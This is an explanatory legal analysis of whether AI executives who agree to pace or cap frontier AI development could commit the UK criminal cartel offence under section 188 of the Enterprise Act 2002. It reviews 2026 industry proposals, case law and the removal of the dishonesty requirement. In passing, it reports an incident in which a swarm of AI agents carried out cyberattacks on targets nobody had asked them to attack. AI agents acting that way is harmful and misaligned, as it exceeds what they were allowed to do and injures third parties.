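# The UK criminal cartel offence and executives who coordinate on AI safety

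## What is the UK cartel offence, and why does it matter to AI executives?

The cartel offence is a crime under section 188 of the United Kingdom's Enterprise Act 2002. An individual commits it by agreeing with someone else that competing businesses will fix prices, limit supply or production, share out markets or customers, or rig bids. The offence applies to individuals, not companies, so an executive who makes such an agreement risks prison whatever happens to the firm.

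The offence became relevant to artificial intelligence in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies publicly called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, citing safety. But an agreement among rivals to build less or sell later looks on its face like an agreement to limit production or supply, and a UK prosecutor no longer has to show that the people who made it were dishonest.

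### What section 188 forbids

Section 188, which sets out the cartel offence, concerns "arrangements" between at least two undertakings, A and B. An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, which includes an AI company. The arrangements are whatever the individuals agree that the undertakings will do, and they are judged by how they would work if they operated as the parties intend. Limits on output are relevant to AI safety, while price-fixing, market-sharing and bid-rigging have little to do with it. Section 188(2)(b), the supply limb, covers arrangements that would limit or prevent A's supply of a product or service in the UK, and section 188(2)(c), the production limb, covers those that would limit or prevent A's production of a product in the UK. In both cases, the arrangements must also restrict B.

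The maximum penalty for the cartel offence is five years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both, according to the *Cartel Offence Prosecution Guidance* (2014) from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. The CMA usually prosecutes the offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Serious Fraud Office can also prosecute there, and anyone else needs the CMA's consent. In Scotland, the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service decides whether to prosecute.

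Prosecutors originally had to prove that the accused had acted dishonestly. Parliament removed that requirement from 1 April 2014 and added exclusions and defences that depend largely on openness about the arrangement. An executive therefore cannot rely solely on a sincere wish to prevent a catastrophe.

The CMA says the offence targets "hardcore cartels", typically secret deals that keep prices up at customers' expense. A safety pact that company heads announce on their own websites doesn't fit that description well. It fits the wording of section 188 much better, and most of the legal difficulty comes from that mismatch.

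### The civil ban, exclusions and defences

A separate civil ban, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, applies to "undertakings", which include the companies themselves. According to The Legal 500, a legal directory, it covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination, if their object or effect is to restrict competition in the UK. When the cartel offence was new, the government said in its notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002* that the civil regime covers a much wider range of conduct than the offence. Civil and criminal cases can also run side by side, and if the CMA decides not to prosecute an individual, it can still pursue the companies.

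The civil ban is more forgiving in one respect. Under section 9 of the 1998 Act, companies can argue that an agreement's efficiencies outweigh its harm to competition. Section 188 has no equivalent, so an executive cannot escape liability by showing that the pact did more good than harm, though a prosecutor might well consider that good when deciding whether to bring a case.

The CMA's concern with cartels extends beyond prices. The Legal 500 notes that the regulator's guidance on leniency for cartel members, revised in October 2025, gives new examples of cartel activity, including collusion to stifle innovation aimed at sustainability objectives. The guidance serves both the civil and criminal regimes, so it does not settle what section 188 covers, but it suggests that a deal to hold back a technology could interest the CMA.

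The cartel offence has both exclusions and defences, and the difference matters in practice to an executive. If an exclusion in section 188A applies, there is no offence. One example is an arrangement under which the parties would publish certain details in an official journal before putting it into effect. A defence in section 188B matters once a person is charged, and the accused has to prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. For example, an executive who never intended to hide the nature of an arrangement from the CMA has a defence, but may have to prove it to a jury.

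### What the AI companies have proposed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower AI progress. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that, in a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

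The essay sets out three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

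The competition problem comes from coordination between companies. Amodei wrote that some forms of it are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He also wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies stop training models.

The same day, *Fortune* published an interview, conducted the day before, with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. The interviewer asked why Altman did not get in a room with Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," Altman answered, adding that he would not "pre-announce private discussions". Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported that it was unclear whether a pause would mean a complete moratorium on some work or only a slowdown, and how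 anyone would monitor it. Altman's hint was vague, but it would interest a competition authority because it suggests that rivals were talking, or soon would be, about something they had not made public.

Altman then endorsed Amodei's call and said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Constantin (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that two of the largest labs had now "agreed a common commitment in public". "Agreed" may be too strong for one company announcing that it will copy another. A promise to give evaluators access does not by itself limit what either company makes or sells.

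Constantin also described what Amodei wanted from Washington: a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without the discussions themselves creating a legal problem. On 14 September, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of ...". The headline of Constantin's (2026) report, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI*, somewhat overstates this. Altman described a step OpenAI could take alone, which was to write a safety case (an explicit argument that a system is safe enough) before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. He also favoured shared industry standards, but the quoted sentence does not commit OpenAI to agreeing limits with its rivals regardless of the law. Within a week, four American consumers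 had nonetheless sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the complaint was built from the companies' public statements.

The proposals became more specific on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own figures. He also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He wanted "an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development". In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that OpenAI's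 and Anthropic's numbers are not directly comparable. Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, so a naive comparison would make them look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Developers would have to agree on a way of measuring before they could set a common limit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He described the steps Anthropic had taken in the meantime as voluntary and unilateral, and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

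On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea of limits in a company post, *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post, quoted two principles from it: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. Downes thought this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but the post does leave the hard parts open. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

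Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own curve of pretraining loss (the same quantity as perplexity in another form) and wrote of being "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing". He also saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

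Kaplan described Pachocki's idea as a set of common limits that labs could adopt "individually". This is a more cautious reading than Pachocki's own talk of an industry standard, and the difference matters in UK law because the cartel offence requires an agreement. A company that sets its own limit is much safer legally than one that promises a rival it will keep to that limit. It is less clear how independent the labs' decisions would be if they all adopted the same limit after months of public discussion.

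As of early December 2026, the companies have publicly made proposals and individual commitments, and published data. They have not announced an agreement between rivals to cap training or hold back models. Amodei says that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated similar steps across the industry", meaning steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Advocating evaluators is quite different from limiting output, though a government's part in any pact raises separate legal questions.

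In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern about safety is probably genuine but argued that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and leave the industry to regulate itself. This dispute has limited bearing on the elements of the cartel offence, since the prosecution does not have to prove a bad motive.

### Three working examples

"Coordination on safety" can refer to very different agreements, and whether one is an offence depends on its terms. Three hypothetical pacts illustrate the differences. None describes an agreement that the executives named above have announced.

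In the test-sharing pact, AI companies agree only to exchange safety test results, and each stays free to train and sell whatever it likes. Some recent public disclosures are similar. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss curves, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. These figures are more about progress and oversight than safety test results, and each company published them instead of exchanging them privately. Pachocki's call for shared norms on evaluating models is closer to the pact. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's measurements gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", which is the usual concern when rivals exchange information.

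The release-delay pact goes further, because the companies agree not to release models above a capability threshold until they have demonstrated specified safeguards. It resembles the second principle in OpenAI's post of 30 November, that passing a threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote about progress in general and this pact restricts only release, so a company could keep training a more powerful model and using it internally.

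Under the training-limit pact, the companies agree to cap or pause the training of more capable models. Pachocki's "common limits" are the closest match, since they would apply to development itself. Amodei's plan also includes limits on the rate of progress, but he has not endorsed a full pause. A cap could also restrict computing power. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit how much computing power companies use to improve capabilities, through legislation or voluntary commitments, while leaving them free to use the rest on safety research. Their definition deliberately leans towards counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, so a pact built on it would restrict some work that doesn't speed up AI.

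## What must a prosecutor prove now that dishonesty is no longer required?

To convict an executive over any of these three pacts, a prosecutor would have to prove every element of section 188 beyond reasonable doubt. For a pact that limits output, the *Enterprise Act 2002* now has these elements:

- an individual
- agreed with at least one other person
- to make or implement arrangements relating to at least two undertakings, A and B, or to bring such arrangements about through others
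- which, if they worked as the parties intended, would limit or prevent A's supply or production in the UK
- and would also restrict B's prices, supply or production there
- with A and B at the same level of the supply or production chain.

The prosecution must also prove that none of the disclosure exclusions in section 188A applies, according to the government's notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, which amended the offence. An executive with a sincere safety motive would probably have based a defence on the old dishonesty requirement.

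### Who can commit the offence, and when

According to the government's notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002*, an individual can commit the offence whether or not he or she had authority to act for the undertaking at the time. Two chief scientists who agreed to cap their labs' training runs could therefore commit it even if neither board knew about the agreement.

Section 188(1) refers only to "one or more other persons", so the other party need not be a rival's chief executive, and intermediaries are also at risk. According to MacCulloch's *The Quiet Decline of the UK Cartel Offence*, Whittle, one of the men who pleaded guilty over a cartel in marine hose, had left one of the member firms and ran the cartel through his own consultancy. The director of a standards body who brokered a cap between AI labs would be a far more sympathetic figure, but could also face charges.

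The crime is complete once the individuals agree. According to the CMA's guidance, the companies need not ever carry out the agreement. Executives who agreed in London to a six-month pause would, on the face of it, have committed the offence even if their boards vetoed the pause the next morning. But prosecutors can pursue an agreement made abroad only if someone has implemented it at least partly in the UK.

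Conduct that falls short of agreement is outside the offence. The CMA gives the example of passing confidential future prices to a competitor, which is not an offence in itself but may be evidence of a cartel agreement. The civil ban is broader because it also covers concerted practices.

What counts as agreeing is less clear. Section 188 does not require a written or legally binding agreement, so a case could depend on whether a nod or a conditional promise amounted to agreement. The trials have done little to clarify this, because only one contested trial had reached a verdict when MacCulloch surveyed the cases, and its defendants reportedly did not dispute what they had done.

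### Restrictions on both companies, at the same level

An agreement to limit output falls within section 188(3) only if it restricts both sides. If one lab promises to stop training larger models and its rival promises only to share test results in return, the arrangement falls outside the section because only the first lab has to limit its output. The CMA's examples of one-sided restrictions include a seller of a business who promises not to compete, and a manufacturer that gains an investor in a production joint venture and promises not to compete with the venture. The companies may still face civil action over terms like these.

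Section 188 does not require the two restrictions to be of the same kind, length or severity. Whatever A agrees to limit, B's restriction can concern price, supply or production. If one lab agreed to hold back a model for a year and the other for a month, the agreement would still be reciprocal.

A capability threshold could make reciprocity harder to prove than it looks. Five labs might agree not to release models above some threshold when everyone involved expects only one of them to reach it while the pact lasts. The pact would formally bind all five, but the offence depends on what the arrangements would do if they worked as the parties intended, so a defence lawyer could argue that this pact would limit only the leader's supply. The prosecutor would presumably answer that the other four were trying to catch up and had promised to stop at the same threshold. The outcome is hard to predict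 and would depend on what the labs expected of one another when they signed.

Section 189 adds that A and B must operate at the same level of the supply chain. Two cloud companies that agreed to ration the computing power they rent to AI labs would meet this requirement, because their agreement would be horizontal. If a cloud company instead agreed with a lab to ration what it rents to that lab, the agreement would be vertical, between supplier and customer, and outside the offence. For companies that both rent out computing power and train their own models, the answer depends on which of those activities the agreement restricts.

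Two labs can be at the same level of supply under the release-delay pact even though nobody has yet put the models on sale. Under section 189 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, it is enough that the arrangements themselves would limit or prevent B's supply at that level. The labs therefore could not argue that this requirement is unmet because their own pact had kept them both out of the market.

### Sharing test results, and copying a rival's pause

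The executives behind the test-sharing pact would rely on its lack of restrictions. The CMA accepts that individuals do not commit the offence if their arrangements do not restrict pricing, supply or production and have nothing to do with bid-rigging. The executives could not rely on the CMA's point about information shared without an agreement, because the pact is clearly an agreement.

A prosecutor could still offer the exchange as evidence of a further, unspoken agreement about timing if the shared files included planned release dates and each lab began to time its launches by the other's. The companies could also face a civil case over the exchange alone. MacCulloch cites two civil decisions that the CMA issued in December 2016 after its investigation into steel water tanks, one on the main cartel and the other on an exchange of information.

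If a lab announces a pause on its own and a rival copies it, neither has agreed to anything, even if the first lab hoped the rival would follow. The prosecution must prove an agreement, and it cannot do so just by showing that customers ended up with the same choice of models as they would have had under a pact. Altman's decision to match Anthropic's offer of access to outside evaluators looked like this kind of copying.

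The risk grows the more an announcement resembles an offer. A lab that says it will pause for six months has announced a decision. If it says it will pause provided its two main rivals do the same, it has invited an answer, and a public "so will we" looks much like acceptance. Section 188 is not limited to private agreements. Investigators would also look for private contact, such as a phone call the night before or a draft statement sent over for comments. Such evidence could show that two apparently independent announcements were the result of an agreement.

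### Why Parliament first required dishonesty

The government proposed the offence in a White Paper of July 2001 because it thought the prospect of prison would deter executives better than fines on their companies did. It wanted to catch only "hard-core cartels" but did not define them. The Director General of Fair Trading then asked Sir Anthony Hammond and Roy Penrose to review the changes that criminal enforcement would need. In November 2001 they recommended an offence based on individuals "dishonestly entering into agreements" to implement such cartels.

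Whelan (2015), in *Section 47 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, collects the reasons for originally requiring dishonesty. The word marked the crime as serious and morally wrong, and might make judges more willing to imprison offenders. Supporters also hoped the requirement would keep detailed economic evidence away from juries and protect agreements that civil competition law would exempt. MacCulloch adds that the offence covered a broad range of conduct, so the mental element had to exclude harmless behaviour.

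Judges applied the test from *Ghosh*, a case decided in 1982. The jury had to decide whether the conduct was dishonest by the ordinary standards of reasonable and honest people, and whether the defendant knew that it was. (The Supreme Court dropped the part about the defendant's knowledge in 2017, in a case about gambling, by which time Parliament had already taken dishonesty out of the cartel offence.)

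The dishonesty test could have helped an AI executive considerably, because plenty of reasonable and honest people would see nothing dishonest in delaying a product that its makers thought dangerous. The White Paper also envisaged defendants arguing that they honestly believed they were complying with competition law. In *IB v R* (2009), an appeal about whether the Crown Court could try the offence, the Court of Appeal declined to say how far a defendant could deny dishonesty on the ground that the arrangement had a public benefit, or that he believed it did. It also declined to predict how deliberate secrecy would affect such a claim. These questions were still open when Parliament removed the dishonesty requirement a few years later.

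The same court settled a narrower point in *R v George* (2010). The Crown had charged four British Airways employees with dishonestly agreeing with three people at Virgin Atlantic to fix the price of passenger flights. The three had immunity and were due to give evidence. The defence argued that the Crown had to prove dishonesty on both sides of the agreement. The judges thought it self-evident that it did not. The subject of "dishonestly agrees" was "an individual", so only the defendant's dishonesty mattered. They would have found it surprising if a dishonest executive could go free because the person on the other side lived in a country where price-fixing was lawful, or had received bad legal advice. The trial collapsed soon afterwards for unrelated reasons.

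*R v George* does not apply directly to a pact made today, because prosecutors no longer have to prove that anyone was dishonest. But its approach probably survives, so the jury would consider each executive's liability separately. A British executive could not escape liability just because an American counterpart had acted in good faith and believed the pact was legal.

### The case for removing dishonesty, and the case against

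In March 2011 the UK government published a consultation on the competition regime that included four options for the cartel offence. All four removed the dishonesty requirement, and each had a different way of keeping the offence from becoming too broad. Whelan found that 49 of the 115 published responses commented on the offence. Of those, 33 thought the government had not made an adequate case for removing dishonesty, and the individual options had even less support.

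| Option | What would narrow the offence instead | Support, on Whelan's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guidance on which agreements prosecutors should pursue | One academic; two business bodies preferred it if reform had to happen |
| 2 | A "white list" of permitted types of agreement | One response |
| 3 | A requirement that the parties acted secretly | Five responses, two of them only as the least bad option |
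| 4 | An exemption for agreements made openly | Three responses, one of them Whelan's own |

Opponents mainly argued that nobody had properly tested the dishonesty requirement. *Tough competition?* (Corker, 2011) pointed out that only two cases had reached court eight years after the offence came into force, and asked whether such a radical change was premature. The marine hose defendants had pleaded guilty under a deal with the American authorities, and the airline trial had collapsed without a verdict on anyone's honesty. Other respondents told the government that the *Ghosh* test worked well enough for other crimes, and that there might have been few prosecutions because the Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, lacked resources or because there were few cartels. Some wanted to keep a clear link between the crime and moral blame.

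Supporters of removing the dishonesty requirement had a more theoretical case, which Whelan sets out at length. The government wanted convictions to harden public attitudes to cartels, but a jury would convict only if it already thought cartels were dishonest. The few surveys available suggested that the British public did not feel strongly about them. The requirement also encouraged defendants to say they had acted to save jobs or help their shareholders. And it did not reliably keep economics out of the courtroom, because a defendant could argue that honest people would not condemn an agreement that competition law allowed, and then call experts to show that it did. The judge in one prosecution accepted that such evidence was potentially relevant.

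Whelan's legal objection to the old offence was that it was uncertain. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to define crimes clearly enough for people to work out in advance, with legal advice if necessary, what is criminal. An agreement that was lawful under the civil rules could still be criminal if a jury thought it dishonest, and a lawyer could not easily predict what a jury would think.

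The best practical evidence for removing the dishonesty requirement came after the reform. In June 2015 a jury at Southwark Crown Court acquitted Clive Dean and Nicholas Stringer, two directors prosecuted by the CMA over price-fixing, customer-sharing and bid-rigging in steel water tanks. It was the first jury verdict in a contested cartel trial, according to *Two Acquittals in the CMA's First Criminal Cartel Trial*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale. The old law, which required dishonesty, applied because the conduct dated from before April 2014.

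The defence argued that the men had wanted to avoid bankruptcy and redundancies. MacCulloch collects reports of the closing arguments, in which the jury heard that the men drove second-hand cars, were paying off mortgages and had not been greedy. The jurors acquitted in less than three hours. The CMA accepted that the jury had not been persuaded of dishonesty, and pointed out that it would not have to prove dishonesty for later conduct. One verdict is weak evidence, and juries do not give reasons. Still, an AI executive would want to make a very similar defence, that the agreement was real but the motives were decent.

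The government chose a version of option 4 in its response to the consultation, *Growth, Competition and the Competition Regime* (2012). Section 47 of the 2013 Act then deleted "dishonestly" from section 188 and added the exclusions for disclosed arrangements. The change applies only if the agreement and the arrangements it concerns both date from 1 April 2014 or later. The new version would therefore apply to any pact that AI companies made in 2026.

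The academic Centre for Competition Policy (2011) had doubted that any of the options would bring a wave of prosecutions, or would avoid the difficulties that arise when defendants claim their cartel was efficient. Whelan supported removing the dishonesty requirement but conceded that removing it alone risked "overcriminalisation", the punishment of conduct that most people do not think wrong. Some theorists believe that overcriminalisation weakens the criminal law's moral authority and its power to deter. Others reply that people learn some of their morality from what the law punishes.

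Whelan's answer to the problem is that a secret cartel deceives customers. A company that offers its goods for sale while hiding a cartel lets customers believe it is competing normally. If it has told them about the cartel, it has not deceived them. The exclusions for disclosed arrangements therefore limit the offence to roughly the cases in which someone misled the customer.

This answer is reasonable for ordinary cartels, whose members rarely want publicity, but it is less suited to a safety pact. Executives who announced their pact in speeches and interviews would not have deceived anyone in the everyday sense, yet they could still fall outside the statutory exclusions if they failed to disclose the required information in the required way. Under the old law they could have asked the jury to consider all the circumstances when deciding whether they had been dishonest, whereas now they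 depend on having met specific disclosure conditions or on proving one of the defences.

The cartel offence is still in force, though a label on the government's legislation website may suggest that Parliament has abolished it. The version dated 25 April 2013 is headed *Enterprise Act 2002* (repealed), but the amended text that replaced it on 1 April 2014 has no such label. The page for section 188A of the Act, which the site's editors describe as up to date to 14 January 2026, still refers to "an offence under section 188(1)". Ashurst's *The UK criminal cartel offence*, a law firm's guide to the revised version, also treats the offence as current law.

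### What the accused must have intended

The prosecution still has to prove intention. MacCulloch describes this as an intention to make or implement one of the listed kinds of arrangement, and bases this reading on the words "if operating as the parties to the agreement intend". Section 188 does not require proof that the defendant intended to break the law, make money or hurt customers, or that the arrangement did any harm.

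The requirement that the defendant agreed should protect people who carry out a pact without knowing about it. In a cartel among makers of concrete drainage products, sales staff at one firm followed their manager's pricing instructions without knowing that the prices came from meetings with competitors. MacCulloch worries about such staff, because the offence covers implementing an arrangement as well as making one, and suggests that one of the new defences might help them. They may not need a defence, since an engineer who stops a training run on her manager's orders, unaware of any deal with a rival lab, can hardly have agreed to implement that deal.

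In its notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the government wrote that the other party must "reciprocally have intended" the agreement to have one of the prohibited results, though that party never had to be dishonest. This could matter for the sort of language AI companies have used in public. A phrase like "evolving limits" could easily leave one executive thinking that both labs have accepted a firm cap and the other thinking that they have endorsed a general aspiration to be careful. In that case, it is doubtful that they have agreed on any arrangements at all. Such a misunderstanding is much harder to claim once the labs settle on a number and a date.

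It is less clear whether the offence covers agreements that delay releases only as a side effect. Suppose several labs agree to run a demanding set of safety tests before every release, knowing that the tests will take two months but not wanting to delay anything. The CMA describes the offence as reserved for arrangements "whose purpose is to fix prices, restrict output, allocate markets or rig bids", and delay is not the purpose of this pact. The statutory test, however, is what the arrangements would do if they operated as the parties intended. Read literally, that could cover the pact, because the tests would hold back supply for two months. A court might well prefer the CMA's narrower reading, since the offence was meant for hardcore cartels, but the word "purpose" comes from the CMA's guidance and does not appear in section 188.

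### Why a safety motive is not a defence in itself

The release-delay and training-limit pacts don't raise this difficulty, because they are agreements to hold back. An executive who agrees to delay a model to prevent a catastrophe intends the delay. Preventing the catastrophe is the motive, and section 188 contains no exception for good motives.

Before 2014, that reason could have led to an acquittal because the prosecution had to prove dishonesty. A judge would now have no basis for telling jurors to acquit on the ground that the executive was honest. The executive could not rely on the pact's benefits either, even if it might save many lives, because the efficiency argument that companies can use in civil cases is not available under section 188.

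Prosecutors consider motive when deciding whether to bring a case. Under the CMA's guidance, they look at whether the individual was trying to increase profits at customers' expense and whether he or she acted openly. The guidance also states that such factors are not elements of the offence that the prosecution must prove to a jury. If the executive is convicted, the court can take them into account in sentencing, which may reduce the sentence but would not remove the conviction.

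Jurors may sympathise with a defendant whatever the judge tells them about the law. MacCulloch expects defence lawyers to keep presenting their clients as decent people who were not acting selfishly, because a jury still has to be willing to label the accused a criminal. MacCulloch wants prosecutors to respond by describing cartels as a form of cheating, which means breaking the market's rules to gain an advantage, whether or not out of greed. That description fits secret bid-rigging much better than a public promise to delay a dangerous model. An AI executive could reasonably hope for a sympathetic jury, but would be unwise to rely on getting one when deciding whether to sign a pact.

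### A crime separate from the civil ban

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the companies broke civil competition law. The main authority on how the offence relates to that law is *IB v R*. The defendant was charged with dishonestly agreeing to fix prices, in a case that could affect trade within the European Union. A 2003 EU regulation left enforcement of EU competition rules to the European Commission and to authorities that each member state designated. The UK had designated the Office of Fair Trading but not the Crown Court. The defendant argued that section 188 was "national competition law" within the meaning of the regulation, so the Crown Court had no power to try him.

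The Court of Appeal rejected this. The judges had no doubt that Parliament created the offence as one of several measures to discourage anti-competitive behaviour. But they read the regulation as covering decisions on whether agreements between undertakings infringe the EU rules and are therefore invalid, and a criminal trial under section 188 involves no such decision. They added that even if section 188 were national competition law, the regulation did not give the designated authorities the sole power to punish people for breaking it.

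The UK has since left the EU, so the argument about the regulation is mostly of historical interest. The separation between the crime and the civil rules still matters, because it means a pact could in principle be lawful for the companies and criminal for the people who agreed it. The Court of Appeal thought the risk of inconsistent results was small. Prosecutions would normally run alongside civil proceedings, and an arrangement that met the definition in section 188(2) would very probably be one that competition law treats as harmful by nature, without proof of its effects. The judges also relied on the EU rules applying directly in English law, which they no longer do.

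That reasoning was sound enough for two airlines or two makers of water tanks. A pact to delay dangerous AI models is a much more plausible candidate for a civil exemption, so civil and criminal law are more likely to conflict. In 2009 the dishonesty requirement would have resolved many such conflicts, because a jury would hesitate to call an executive dishonest for joining a pact they had good grounds to think lawful. Today, an executive with the same belief could not use it to contest any element of the offence.

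## Could limiting AI development count as limiting production or supply?

An agreement to keep finished AI models off the market probably limits supply under section 188. An agreement to train less powerful models or delay training is much harder to classify, because the section covers production and supply but does not list research. No UK court appears to have ruled on either kind of agreement.

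The closest commentary concerns American law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a coordinated pause as "in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products". An American court that saw the pause as an output restriction would hold it illegal per se, without considering any justification. But Felstead counts limits on the "development", production or availability of products as output restrictions. Section 188 does not mention development, so the American analysis cannot settle the question in the UK.

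### The wording of the two limbs

Under the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the supply limb covers arrangements that would "limit or prevent supply by A ... of a product or service", and the production limb covers arrangements that would "limit or prevent production by A ... of a product". Section 188(3) repeats both for B. The ellipses replace the words "in the United Kingdom", which matter a great deal when most of the companies are American.

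The phrase "limit or prevent" covers partial cuts as well as complete stops. Section 188 sets no minimum size or length, so a six-week delay could qualify as easily as a six-year one, though a prosecutor would surely consider the length. The agreement's label matters little, because the test is how the parties intend it to work. Labs that called their agreement a safety standard would still have limited supply if they planned to sell less or sell later.

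The production limb covers products but not services. An agreement among accountants to take on fewer clients, for example, limits the supply of a service but falls outside the production limb. Whether that limb could apply to AI companies therefore depends largely on whether a trained model counts as a product.

### Is a trained model a product?

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Others keep them on servers they control and sell access through a chat subscription or an interface for other companies' software. Neither section 188 nor section 189 defines "product" or "service".

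The supply limb covers both products and services, so it hardly matters which one an AI model is. Access over the internet looks like a service, and a downloadable file looks like a product.

The production limb is more difficult. Weights resemble a product because they result from a long and expensive process and a developer can copy, license or sell them. A developer that publishes its weights supplies the weights themselves. But if a company keeps the weights on its servers, they look more like equipment for providing a service. Airlines that agreed to train fewer pilots would be limiting the flights they could offer in future, but people would not normally say they had limited the production of a product. A defence lawyer would make a similar argument about an agreement to limit training runs.

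The prosecutor could answer that companies often produce things they never sell, such as the malt a brewery makes from barley for its own beer. The production limb does not require the company to supply the product to anyone. Section 189 also refers to levels in a "production chain", which suggests that the limb covers things made well before the final sale.

English cases on whether software counts as "goods" help a little. In the Court of Appeal in *St Albans v ICL* (1996), Sir Iain Glidewell thought a disk carrying a program was goods but the program itself was not. In *Computer Associates v Software Incubator* (2018), the same court held that downloaded software was not goods under the rules protecting commercial agents. The UK Supreme Court referred that case to the EU's Court of Justice, which took the opposite view in 2021 for software sold with a perpetual licence. The Consumer Rights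 Act 2015 has separate rules for "digital content", which it defines as data "produced and supplied in digital form".

None of this decides what "product" means in a criminal statute about cartels. "Goods" traditionally means things a person can touch, and "product" is a looser word. The 2015 definition is probably the most useful to a prosecutor, because it shows that Parliament naturally speaks of producing data. A court would probably accept that weights intended for sale or licensing are a product. It would be less likely to accept this for weights used only to run a service, and less likely still for a model that a lab trains purely to help its own researchers.

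### What Parliament left out of section 188

A lawyer defending an executive over an agreement to cap AI training would start by comparing the criminal offence with the civil ban. Section 2(2)(b) of the *Competition Act 1998* lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment" as an example of anti-competitive agreements. Section 188 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, which Parliament passed four years later, keeps production and adds supply, but omits markets, technical development and investment.

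The omission of technical development from section 188 is unlikely to be an oversight. The drafters plainly had the Competition Act 1998 in mind, since they took the definition of "undertaking" from it. In its notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the government also calls the criminal activities a "sub-set" of the civil ones. If every limit on technical development were also a limit on production, the criminal offence would be no narrower than the civil ban on this point, and Parliament would have had no need to mention technical development in the 1998 Act.

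The CMA's prosecution guidance similarly lists "the stifling of innovation" only among the wider effects that a prosecutor should consider when deciding whether a case is in the public interest. By that stage the prosecutor must already have enough evidence of an agreement on prices, supply, production, markets or bids.

The omission means that limiting technical development is not enough on its own for the offence. But an agreement that limits technical development may also limit production, and if it does, the production limb applies. The examples in section 2(2) of the 1998 Act overlap, and nothing in the Act suggests that an agreement can belong to only one of them.

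How much this argument helps an executive therefore depends on the pact. If several labs agreed not to let AI systems design their successors without a person approving each step, they would be restraining a way of doing research. Each lab could still make and sell whatever models it liked, though by slower methods, so it is hard to see how either limb would apply unless the labs meant the rule to hold back particular models. The argument is also fairly strong for a cap on computing power, because a lab that agrees to buy or rent fewer chips has limited its investment, and a purchase by A is not a supply by A. The prosecutor would also have to prove that less computing power would have meant fewer or later models. The argument has almost no force for an agreement to keep a finished model off the market.

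### Other arguments against coverage

The words "directly or indirectly" appear in section 188 only in connection with fixing a price. The government's notes give examples of indirect price-fixing, such as agreements on rebates, transport charges or methods of quotation. A defence lawyer could argue that Parliament deliberately covered indirect methods of fixing prices but chose not to cover indirect methods of limiting supply. A training cap affects supply only indirectly, through the models that the labs do not build.

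The argument from the missing words "directly or indirectly" is weak. "Fix a price" is narrow and needs those words to cover rebates, whereas "limit or prevent" is already broad. The 1998 Act also uses the words for prices but not in its example about production, and the drafters of section 188 may have copied that pattern. At most, the omission would matter where the chain of cause and effect is long, as with a pact on hiring researchers that might slow a product two years later.

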